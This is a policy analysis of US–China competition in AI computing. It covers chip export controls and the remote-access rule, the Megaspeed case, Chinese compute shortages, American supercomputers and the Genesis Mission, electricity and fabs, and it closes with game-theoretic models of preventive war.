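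Selling H200s to China could leave Americans with fewer chips, depending on whether the H200s come from existing stock. Nvidia had about 700,000 of them unsold in late 2025. Its quarterly sales of H100s and H200s had fallen from 791,000 to 23,000 in just over a year, as customers moved to newer chips. The Institute for Progress therefore found only weak evidence that selling the existing stock would delay American orders. It also said that some American buyers might have wanted the chips at the price China was paying, reportedly $27,000 each.

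Making new H200s for China, however, would take memory from other chips, because memory makers had already sold all their high-bandwidth memory for 2026. An H200 needs six stacks, and Nvidia's newer B200 needs eight of the same kind, so 100,000 H200s use as much memory as 75,000 B200s. The B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, compared with 15,832 for the H200. For each H200 that Nvidia makes for China, the United States would therefore lose 0.75 × 36,000 ÷ 15,832, or about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains. The Institute for Progress treats this as a maximum, because the calculation assumes that memory makers cannot increase their output.

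Beijing did more than Washington to limit the sales. It held back imports to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Those chips had computing power equal to about half of all the AI computing power China had legally bought or made by the end of 2025. Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the chips, but gave no reason.

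### Rented chips and the Megaspeed case

The October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. It did not specify whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a Chinese company that only rented it. Chinese companies took advantage of this, and data centres multiplied in South-East Asia.

BIS released a rule against such rentals on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), requires a licence for advanced chips going to any foreign data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or about 20 other countries. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre crosses the threshold with its 758th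 H100. National Law Review (2026) calculates that four of Nvidia's GB300 racks, each with 72 newer chips, would also exceed it.

That is a low limit. DeepSeek trained V3, the model it released in 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. The main run took about two months, and with 758 chips it would have taken about five months. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips under the threshold for experiments or for a model of that generation, but not for a 2026 frontier model. It could try renting small blocks from many data centres, but a large training run needs its chips to share work, and BIS adds up the capacity of centres that share work over a network.

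The rule makes chip sellers responsible for knowing who rents the chips. A seller must obtain the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use. The rule also covers chips already in place. Data centres that were serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A separate provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter reports the sale.

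The rule has gaps. Chinese companies may still rent chips in American data centres, because those chips have not been exported. BIS exempted systems that recommend videos or products. It will also judge licence applications case by case, which leaves room for exceptions.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover computing power provided as a service, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, and had supported a bill to give it authority over such services. The House has passed the bill but the Senate has not. BIS now says that many of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, a position that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as open to challenge.

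The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion that it was also diverting chips to China. Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, the same month that American agents inspected it. But a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given permission.

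In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. On 23 November the board reinstated him, and the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had announced no charges against it by that date.

More than two years may therefore have passed between the first suspicion and the listing. Diplomacy seems to be part of the reason. The Korea Times reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, wrote the remote-access rule. A control is weaker than its text suggests if it depends on the state of relations with Beijing at the time.

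### Whether the controls backfire

Critics argue that export controls cost American companies money that would fund the research keeping America ahead. So far the cost has been small. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 2% of its $115.8 billion revenue, based on figures in Mathur (2026), *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*.

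The remote-access rule could cost Nvidia more. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it would cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is 10–14% of the current annual rate. Nvidia replied that it had enough other customers waiting to make up the difference. This is believable while chips are scarce, but it would stop being true if demand fell.

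A more serious objection, which Huang has made for years, is that the controls give Huawei a protected market. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead, and their engineers improve Huawei's software by using it. Huawei's share of Chinese AI processor sales roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025. The bank UBS expects Chinese chip designers together to supply nearly 90% of the market in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, according to Hindustan Times.

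A rising domestic share does not necessarily mean that China has more chips. Suppose that Chinese companies supply 40 units of computing power and foreign ones 60. If domestic output doubles to 80 and foreign sales fall to 10, the domestic share rises from 40% to 89%, yet China gets 90 units instead of 100. Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. It planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026, far fewer than Chinese companies wanted, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Extra demand can't raise output much while Huawei's suppliers lack machines and memory.

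Export controls may hurt American companies later, through software. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, and Alibaba is using chips it designed itself to train the next version of Qwen. Once engineers have rewritten their programs for Chinese chips, they have less reason to return to Nvidia. Zhang Yi, who runs the Chinese research firm iiMedia, predicts in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that the change will become "irreversible".

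Selling China more chips might not have prevented its push for self-sufficiency. Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips, and it turned away most of the H200s when Washington offered them. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, concludes that Chinese leaders had already decided not to depend on foreign technology. The H200 episode is imperfect evidence for this, because by 2026 several rounds of American restrictions had given Beijing good reason to distrust the supply. The controls probably sped up a policy that China would have followed anyway.

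The other common objection is that smugglers evade the controls. This is a serious weakness, since they may have supplied about a third of China's own stock of AI chips. Prosecutors have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are. Neither prosecution nor tracking will stop smuggling altogether, but a buyer cannot plan a data centre of several hundred thousand chips around smugglers, because a single arrest may cut off the supply.

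### Whether LineShine proves that the controls failed

LineShine took first place on the TOP500 despite more than a decade of American restrictions on Chinese supercomputing. Washington aimed the 2015 refusal, the 2021 listings and part of the 2022 rule at scientific machines, so its concern was not limited to AI. The 2022 rule defined a supercomputer as a system with a 64-bit peak of at least 100 petaflops in a limited space, and LineShine's peak is 27 times as high. If the controls were meant to stop China from building the largest scientific machines, they failed, probably by 2021, when OceanLight seems to have passed an exaflop.

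The controls may still have made these machines worse or more expensive. With unrestricted access to American GPUs, Chinese builders might have matched El Capitan's energy efficiency. But if China had an exaflop machine before the United States did, the controls can't have delayed its best scientific computers by much.

LineShine is weak evidence on whether export controls are slowing China in AI. Each of its processors does 240 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 3,840, below the 4,800 at which the strictest chip limit begins. China therefore reached the top of the TOP500 with a chip slower than those Washington most wants to keep from it. Together, the H200s waiting in Hong Kong can do more than 50 times as many 16-bit operations per second as LineShine.

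The controls are better judged by how many AI chips China would have without them. Before the controls, China accounted for 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue, according to CFR. If China still bought a fifth of Nvidia's output, it would receive about 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026. That is more than five times what Epoch AI expects from Huawei, and more than ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total, including rented and smuggled chips.

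China might not have been able to afford so many. At $27,000 per H100-equivalent, the reported price of an H200, they would cost about $124 billion. The research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 large Chinese companies to spend $139 billion on all their AI infrastructure in 2026, according to *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). Newer chips offer more computing power per dollar, so the actual cost would be lower but still very large.

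Logan Wright, a partner at Rhodium, thinks that in the long run a lack of money will probably limit China more than a lack of chips. Chinese companies' AI laboratories earn less than 8% of what the companies are spending. CFR argues the reverse, that Chinese companies spend little because they cannot buy the chips. Both explanations can be true. The controls explain much of the low spending up to 2025, but Rhodium expects spending to double in 2026, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are now spending more cash than they bring in. So lifting the controls today would help China less than the counterfactual of 4.6 million chips suggests.

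### Chinese laboratories short of chips

In late 2026 several leading Chinese AI companies said they were short of computing power. Since mid-November DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read, reportedly to free chips for training. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions in July, soon after releasing Kimi K3, and limited use again in October. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told reporters that shortages had repeatedly slowed their research during the year.

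Larger companies have similar problems. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer, and Alibaba's chief executive expects the shortage to last two more years. Tencent plans to close some loss-making businesses to pay for chips, according to *算力告急！腾讯、阿里、字节、DeepSeek密集出招* (2026) on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney.

Some of this evidence is weak. Moonshot ran short of computing power months before the remote-access rule, so the rule cannot have caused the shortage. American companies were short too, and Microsoft said in January 2026 that customers wanted more than it could supply. Managers also have an obvious reason to blame American restrictions when their models are late.

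Two other observations are harder to explain without the controls. Tom's Hardware cites reports that data centres in Asia have had spare capacity since the rule tightened rentals. If chips sit idle in the region while Chinese companies say they need them, the rule is probably stopping those companies from renting them. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) describes how some older and weaker computing capacity inside China goes unused, partly because the software does not fit it, while advanced capacity is scarce. China's shortage is mainly of the good chips that Washington restricts.

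The shortage affects some Chinese companies more than others. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have stockpiles of Nvidia chips and are first in line for Huawei's best products. Smaller laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai make no profit and need to release new models to attract investors, so a long delay could put them out of business. Companies that build products on existing models have barely noticed the shortage. Jia Zijian, who founded an education company in China, told the AFP news agency that few such companies train their own models, and that those that do can manage without the most powerful chips.

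### How much delay the controls can buy

The Institute for Progress's estimate of the American lead implies that each doubling of computing power corresponds to about 3.25 months. Losing a fraction f of its computing power would therefore set China back by roughly 3.25 × log₂(1/(1 − f)) months. For the loss of rented chips, f depends on the source. The institute attributes nearly a quarter of China's supply to rentals and another fifth to smuggling, while ChinaTalk attributes two-fifths to rentals alone.

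| What China loses | Share of its computing power | Doublings lost | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips, lower estimate | 25% | 0.4 | 1.3 months |
| Rented chips, higher estimate | 40% | 0.7 | 2.4 months |
| Rented and smuggled chips | 45% | 0.9 | 2.8 months |

Even perfect enforcement against renting and smuggling would add only about three months to China's lag by this measure, and enforcement will be imperfect. Middlemen may be able to lease chips in Japan or Kazakhstan, and Beijing could let the H200s in from Hong Kong.

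The calculation may also understate the effect on the best models, because it treats all computing power as equal. Rented and smuggled chips are mostly Nvidia's, which Chinese laboratories prefer for training, and Huawei's chips cannot yet fully replace them. Some companies also depend on rentals much more than average. ByteDance leases 60–70% of its computing power, according to the 21st Century Business Herald. Losing all of that would set ByteDance back four to six months, though some of it is probably inside China.

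Losing chips hurts an AI company's ability to serve customers more than the capability of its models. A company that loses 40% of its chips falls only a couple of months behind, but it can immediately serve 40% fewer customers.

CSIS and Hindustan Times disagree about how long any delay will last. CSIS expects the controls to have more effect over time. It argues that China can now gather enough chips from various sources to match one large American training run, but that by 2030 a single frontier model may need millions of chips, too many to gather this way. Hindustan Times expects the restrictions to hurt China badly at first but to become less effective as Chinese chip makers improve. They disagree about whether Chinese factories can increase their output faster than the number of chips needed for a frontier model grows. Epoch AI's forecasts support CSIS's view until about 2028 and become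 much less certain after 2030.

The outcome after 2030 depends more on the rules for chip-making machines than on the rules for chips. If the Netherlands and Japan keep selling China immersion lithography machines, Chinese factories can use the years of delay to expand, and new limits on Nvidia's exports would do little to stop them.

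## Building more at home: machines, electricity and people

The United States can also try to keep its lead by building more computing capacity at home. The Institute for Progress estimates that doubling American computing power would increase the lead in AI models by as much as halving China's would. Unlike export controls, new machines would also help the American users who reported shortages in the 2019 survey. But building costs far more than writing an export rule, and some inputs take much longer to supply than others.

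### Discovery, Lux and Doudna

In October 2025 the Energy Department announced two machines for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Discovery and Lux, at a combined cost of more than $1 billion, according to TechInformed's *US Department of Energy and AMD to deploy two AI supercomputers*. It had already ordered a third, Doudna, for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California.

Discovery is the most likely of the three to take first place back from LineShine. It will replace Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which expects delivery in 2028 and the first users in 2029. The laboratory promises much better performance than Frontier but has not published the machine's size. Chips and Cheese's *SC25*, an analysis by a hardware website, assumes that each of its AMD MI430X chips will do 211 trillion 64-bit operations per second. If Discovery reaches 64% of its peak speed in the test, as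 El Capitan does, it will need about 16,300 of these chips to match LineShine. Frontier has more than twice that many chips, so the target looks reachable. China could have a faster machine by then, since LineShine took only about three years to develop.

Lux is much smaller and is already running. It came 14th on the November 2026 TOP500 list with 0.22 exaflops, a tenth of LineShine's speed. At 8-bit precision, its roughly 4,000 chips reach 20 exaflops, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than half of LineShine's figure on the same measure, and less than 1% of Colossus 2's.

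Lux is more interesting for how it was bought. AMD paid part of the cost, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory reserves half of the machine's time for public research and half for AMD and paying customers. The Energy Department first aimed for early 2026, but by July StorageReview's *AMD’s Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* put the start of research projects in October. Even with that delay, Lux went from announcement to the TOP500 in about 13 months. Discovery will take about five years from the Energy Department's request for bids in July 2024 to its first users.

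Doudna was due in 2026, according to Berkeley Lab's *DOE Announces New Supercomputer Powered by Dell and NVIDIA* (2025), but it was not among the ten fastest machines on the November list. It will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and have more than ten times the performance of Perlmutter, the laboratory's current machine. In March 2026 Berkeley Lab (2026) announced the delivery of Cech, a system with 144 older Nvidia chips. Staff can practise on it before Doudna arrives.

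### Whether AI chips can still run simulations

Nvidia's Rubin chip does 33 trillion 64-bit operations per second, one trillion fewer than the four-year-old H100, according to TechBriefly's *Nvidia Rubin GPUs 200 teraFLOPS FP64 from software emulation* (2026). *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) predicts that Nvidia's 64-bit progress will slow further because AI does not need that precision.

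Nvidia's answer is emulation, which gets 64-bit accuracy out of low-precision circuits. The best-known method, the Ozaki scheme, cuts each number into short slices, multiplies the slices and adds up the results. A 64-bit number has 53 significant binary digits, so eight slices of seven digits are enough. Multiplying every slice of one number by every slice of another takes 64 multiplications, or 36 if the software skips the pairs too small to affect the answer. The method is therefore worthwhile only on chips that are far more than 36 times as fast at low precision as at 64-bit. Rubin is one, and Nvidia says emulation raises its 64-bit speed to 200 trillion operations per second.

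That figure applies only to multiplying matrices. It may also depend on the data, because numbers of very different sizes can need more slices for the same accuracy. Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* describes a project to find out when the method is safe and when hidden overhead cancels a speed-up of up to 13-fold.

AMD, which sells a rival chip that doesn't rely on emulation, doubts that emulation will work well on real programs. According to Mujtaba's *AMD MI430X Is The "Highest Performance" FP64 GPU Ever Built*, AMD claims that Discovery's chip is up to six times as fast as Rubin at 64-bit arithmetic. That figure fits a comparison with Rubin running without emulation. With emulation, the two chips would be about equal at multiplying matrices, but AMD's would still be faster at other 64-bit arithmetic.

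For many simulations this contest hardly matters, because memory speed limits them more than arithmetic does. Each chip in Lux can read about a trillion 64-bit numbers per second and do 78 trillion operations on them, so a program must do about 78 operations for every number it reads to keep the chip busy. A weather model typically does fewer than ten. AI chips have very fast memory, so they run such programs better than you would expect from their 64-bit speed. NVIDIA (2026) therefore recommends Vera Rubin for climate modelling and fluid dynamics, and Los Alamos, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories, has ordered a machine that uses it.

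The programs most at risk do a lot of 64-bit arithmetic that programmers can't easily rewrite as matrix multiplication. *A Precision Emulation Approach to the GPU Acceleration* (2026) points out that university computing centres now have to choose between hardware for AI and hardware for these programs. The Energy Department can afford both. According to *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), it chose AMD's chips for Discovery and Nvidia's for Doudna, and treats emulation of 64-bit arithmetic as a fallback.

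### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. Under it, the Energy Department is building a single platform through which scientists can use government supercomputers, laboratory data and commercial AI models. The mission's director, Darío Gil, wants to double the productivity of American research and development within a decade, which would require growth of about 7% a year. He puts American spending on research and development at about $1 trillion a year, according to MeriTalk. It will be hard to tell whether productivity has doubled, because Gil and the laboratory directors have declined to judge the mission by any single result.

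The Energy Department received more than 5,000 proposals and has funded 297 projects. Universities lead 168 of the 278 it chose in July 2026, and national laboratories lead 87, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*. Most are small; FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports $250 million for the July group, an average of $900,000 each. Twelve larger projects shared $159 million in October. One of them is a simulation of a fusion device that could help the device's operators plan each run.

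Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission and companies another $2.5 billion, much of it in computing time and access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The largest known share comes from the Defense Department, which planned to contribute more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission*. The total is less than 1% of the country's annual research spending. The mission can double productivity only if other laboratories and companies copy methods developed with its money.

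Congress has offered less money than Gil hoped for. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office, mainly to set up AI supercomputers, and both chambers refused. A Senate draft would provide about $468 million for Genesis work. FedScoop's *Energy needs 'a lot more' funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* reports that the White House also proposed a 13% cut to the Energy Department's Office of Science, which pays for the computing centres at Oak Ridge and Berkeley. Scientists would then have to become about 15% more productive to get the same amount done.

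### Company spending

Private companies spend far more than the government. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts American data-centre investment in 2026 at around $800 billion and expects $139 billion from Chinese companies. ByteDance could account for a large part of the Chinese total. It was considering spending up to $70 billion, almost three times what it spent in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (the headline is in Singapore dollars).

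Ke Yan, an analyst quoted in the same article, thinks the real gap is narrower because data centres cost less to build in China. He has a point about land, labour and electricity. But Chinese companies would need to get almost six times as much from each dollar to close the gap, and chips, the biggest expense, are not obviously cheaper for them.

American companies may not keep spending at this rate. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only Microsoft covered its spending from its operations. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one big AI investor to announce a cut within six months. Other companies still plan to expand, including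 SpaceX, which has scheduled $278 billion for 2027, three times its 2026 budget, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

If American spending fell by a quarter, it would still be more than four times China's. A crash would be more serious, although Chinese companies also depend on investors' enthusiasm and could suffer from it too.

Companies use their private data centres for their own models and customers, so these sites do not automatically help public science or the military. Sensitive government work also needs security that an ordinary commercial site may not have. Oak Ridge has to run Lux under special controls before researchers can use export-controlled data on it, and classified work needs isolated machines.

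The government can pay for access to companies' computing power, as it did with Lux, or accept donations. The $2.5 billion that companies have promised to the Genesis Mission is about 0.3% of this year's American data-centre spending, so they could give more. But laboratories that want their own machines must compete with these companies for chips and memory.

### Electricity

China added 543 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, including 315 of solar, 119 of wind and about 93 of coal and gas, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025* (2026). The United States added 53 gigawatts, according to the official count in EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). The American figure includes 15 gigawatts of batteries, which store electricity but do not generate it. China added about 14 times as much capacity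 as the United States did excluding batteries.

Chinese solar panels average only about 13% of their full output because of nights and clouds, so the 315 gigawatts supply the equivalent of about 40 gigawatts of steady power. Colossus needed 300 megawatts for 200,000 H100s, or 1.5 kilowatts each. At that rate, 40 gigawatts could still run about 27 million H100s, more than the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025.

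China's plants are also running less. The average large plant produced the equivalent of 3,119 hours at full power in 2025, 312 fewer than in 2024, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). Some of the fall is due to solar panels, which lower the average because they produce nothing at night. Some is due to power that the grid could not absorb, and the magazine expects grid access and storage to determine how quickly China can use its new plants. By June 2026 China had 4,040 gigawatts installed, while its highest demand, in July, was 1,551 gigawatts, according to Global Times' *China's electricity generation capacity hits 4.04 billion kilowatts by end-June* (2026).

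The United States has much less room. ChinaTalk's estimate for October 2026 put the American stock at more than 30 million H100-equivalents. If newer chips need about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, including cooling, doubling that stock would take some 30 gigawatts of steady supply. The 27 gigawatts of large-scale solar added in 2025 produce only six or seven gigawatts on average. Developers plan to add a record 86 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, but 43 are solar, 24 are batteries and only six are gas.

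A data centre needs power generation, a grid connection and chips, and a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. A new power plant does not help unless the grid can carry its electricity to the data centre. The local utility may first have to build a substation or a long transmission line, which can take years longer than building the data centre.

In the United States, the hardest part of building a data centre is often getting power to the site. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that he might have chips in storage that he could not plug in. Some companies now avoid waiting for the grid by putting gas turbines beside their data centres, although turbine makers also have long backlogs. Chips and memory are scarce too, so faster grid connections would not remove every limit on American growth.

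China's limit is clearly chips. Its surplus electricity lets companies run less efficient processors, but it can't replace processors that Huawei hasn't made. This could change after 2030 if Chinese factories catch up. Antena 3's *China a construit, doar în ultimii patru ani, mai multe capacităţi energetice* reports that Samantha Dart, an analyst at Goldman Sachs, expects electricity to become a bottleneck for the United States but not for China, and thinks the lead in AI could eventually move to China. Her argument holds only if China solves its chip problem before the United States solves its power problem.

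Federal policy has both helped and hindered the effort to build more at home. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres, and the Energy Department offered land at Oak Ridge and three other federal sites. The same month he signed a tax law that withdraws credits from wind and solar projects that start too late, although solar makes up half of the new generating capacity planned for 2026.

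### Chip factories

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to support American chip factories and gave their builders a 25% tax credit, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. The best-known project it has supported is TSMC's site in Arizona. TSMC announced the factory in May 2020, two years before the act passed, but the act's grants probably made it larger. The site began volume production in late 2024 and produced its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025.

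The Arizona factory does not yet make finished AI chips. Its wafers have had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory. Amkor, an American packaging company, plans to start production at its own Arizona plant in early 2028. Intel, TSMC's main American rival, struggled to find customers for its factories. In August 2025 the government took about a tenth of Intel's shares in exchange for grants it had not yet paid the company.

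Moving chip production to Arizona adds little to American computing power by itself, because American companies would have bought the same chips from Taiwan. It does protect those companies if Taiwan's factories stop. It widens the computing lead only if the new factories raise the world's output of chips, and for now the supply of memory chips would limit that too.

### Researchers

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the latest year, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index. These figures imply that arrivals had already fallen by almost half before that year. China and other countries now offer good jobs too, so American policy can't explain all of the decline.

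Visa policy has probably made it worse. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on new H-1B petitions for skilled workers outside the country. Large AI companies can pay that for someone they want, but most universities and start-ups can't. The loss could be serious because American AI depends heavily on immigrants. The think tank MacroPolo found that among leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, slightly more had taken their first degrees in China than in the United States.

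These figures measure arrivals, and a country can rely for some years on the researchers it already has. A drop in 2025 would have its main effect around 2030, when the missing doctoral students would have become senior researchers. Automated research might make people less important by then, but the outcome would then depend even more on chips and electricity.

Public research money has the same long delay. Congress has so far resisted the deepest cuts the White House proposed, but a laboratory that expects its budget to fall may stop hiring before any cut happens.

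### How soon each measure could work

The times below are rough. They assume that Washington acts now, and they run to the first noticeable effect.

| Measure | Time to first effect | What it would mainly improve |
|---|---|---|
| Buying time on private clusters | Weeks to months | AI work in public laboratories |
| Easier visas for trained researchers | Months to a year | Research staff |
| Small public machines like Lux | About a year | AI work in public laboratories |
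| Grid connections and on-site power | One to three years | Total AI computing |
| A flagship machine like Discovery | Two to three years if already ordered, about five if not | Scientific simulation |
| Chip factories | Four to five years | Security of supply |
| Research budgets and doctoral training | Five to ten years | New ideas and senior staff |

Renting computers and ordering small ones are the quickest measures, but they barely change the balance with China because renting moves American computing power from one user to another and small machines add only a tiny amount. Visa policy is the easiest to change, since the president imposed the H-1B fee by proclamation and can remove it the same way, but foreign researchers may not trust a policy that the next proclamation could reverse.

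Before 2030, faster grid connections would probably do the most for the American lead in AI computing, because companies already have the money and in some cases the chips. Faster connections would not help the United States take back first place in scientific computing from LineShine. That requires a machine with strong 64-bit performance, and the Energy Department does not expect Discovery before 2028.

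## The argument that losing the lead would make war more likely

The United States probably won't retake first place from LineShine before 2028, and China might catch up in AI chips some time after 2030. Some people fear that such a decline is dangerous in itself, because a country that expects to be weaker later has a reason to fight while it is still strong. A war that starts for this reason is a preventive war. (Power transition theory, which expects trouble when a rising state draws level with the leading one, makes a related claim.)

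The fear applies to whichever country expects to fall behind. That may be the United States in scientific supercomputing, but China's share of AI computing is shrinking, so for now Chinese leaders have more reason than American ones to think that waiting will weaken their position.

### Why rational governments might fail to make a deal

War kills people and destroys wealth, so two governments would both be better off if they could agree in advance on the terms a war would lead to and avoid fighting it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon asked why governments sometimes can't reach such an agreement.

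He explains preventive war as a commitment problem. A rising state doesn't want to fight while it is still weak, so it will promise its rival good terms for years to come. But no court or police force can hold it to that promise. Once it is stronger, it can demand more, and the declining state will have to give in. If the declining state foresees this, it may choose to fight now, even though both sides would prefer the promised terms to a war.

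In Fearon's account, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of the Russian army. A stronger Russia could have pursued its aims in the Balkans without attacking anyone, and Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, might have broken up as a result. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war. He doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would let Austria act against Serbia.

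The same problem would arise if China took the lead in a technology that decided wars. Beijing might sincerely promise not to use its new strength to push American forces out of the western Pacific, but Washington could not hold it to that promise ten years later.

### A two-round model

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how large a decline has to be before it leads to war. Two countries dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two rounds. They can divide it by agreement or fight over it. A war in the first round settles both rounds and costs the declining side c. That side's chance of winning a war is p in the first round and falls to q in the second.

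If the declining side fights at once, it can expect 2p − c. If it waits, its rival can offer at most the whole prize, 1, in the first round. In the second round, the rival only has to offer what the declining side could get by fighting then, q − c, or nothing if that is negative. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 plus the larger of q − c and 0.

If p is 0.7 and c is 0.1, fighting now is worth 1.3 and waiting is worth up to 0.9 + q, so the declining side fights only if q is below 0.4. Nuclear weapons might raise c to 0.5. Fighting would then be worth 0.9, while waiting could bring at least 1 even if q fell to zero, so the declining side would never fight.

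| Chance of winning now (p) | Cost of war (c) | The declining side attacks if its later chance (q) is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Never attacks |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | Below 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | Never attacks |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Below 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Below 0.8 |

In general, a country attacks only if q and c are both below 2p − 1. A country with no better than an even chance of winning never attacks, because it has too little to preserve. A country that is almost sure to win might attack over a small decline. If war costs more than one round's prize, no decline is large enough to make a country attack.

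A government also has to foresee its decline, or it has no reason to act. The attack must then stop the decline, which is assumed in the model because a war settles both rounds. If the rival could rebuild and overtake anyway, fighting would bring only p − c in the first round, which is always less than the 1 the government could get by waiting.

### Fast and slow declines

Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analyzed bargaining over many rounds. Suppose that war would permanently destroy a fraction d of whatever the two countries are disputing, and that the declining country's chance of winning drops by Δ in a single round. If both countries care about the future nearly as much as the present, bargaining breaks down when Δ(1 − d) exceeds d. Here Δ(1 − d) is what the declining country loses by waiting one more round, and d is what the two countries save by staying at peace.

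If war would destroy a fifth of the value, Δ has to exceed 0.25. A fall of 30 percentage points in one round would pass that threshold. The same fall spread evenly over three rounds would not, because the rising country would have enough to compensate the declining one at each step. If war would destroy half the value or more, no fall could be large enough. A round is roughly the time two governments need to reach a new bargain, so a decline is fast in this sense if it passes the threshold before they can reach one.

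A related problem arises when the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union asked Finland for some small islands to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought Stalin would use the islands to demand more, and the two countries went to war. Chips are like those islands in that a government that sells them to its rival faces a stronger rival in the next negotiation. But Powell shows that concessions of this kind lead to war only if a single one causes a large jump in power, as giving up a mountain pass might. Chips are easier to divide. The American rules on Nvidia's H200 cap the number sold, and Washington could lower the cap or stop the sales.

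These models predict that a rising state will wait rather than fight, yet *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) cites Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states that went to war. A country can also be rising in one respect and falling in another, as China may be in computing. A model with a single measure of strength can't predict which trend will matter more to the country's leaders.

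### Secrecy about who is ahead

Fearon's other main explanation for war is that governments keep their real strength secret and have reasons to mislead each other about it. In 1904 Japan knew much more than Russia did about how good the Japanese army had become. Russia thought Japan was too weak to attack it and made no serious concessions. The Russians would not have believed the Japanese if they had said their army was excellent, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning harder.

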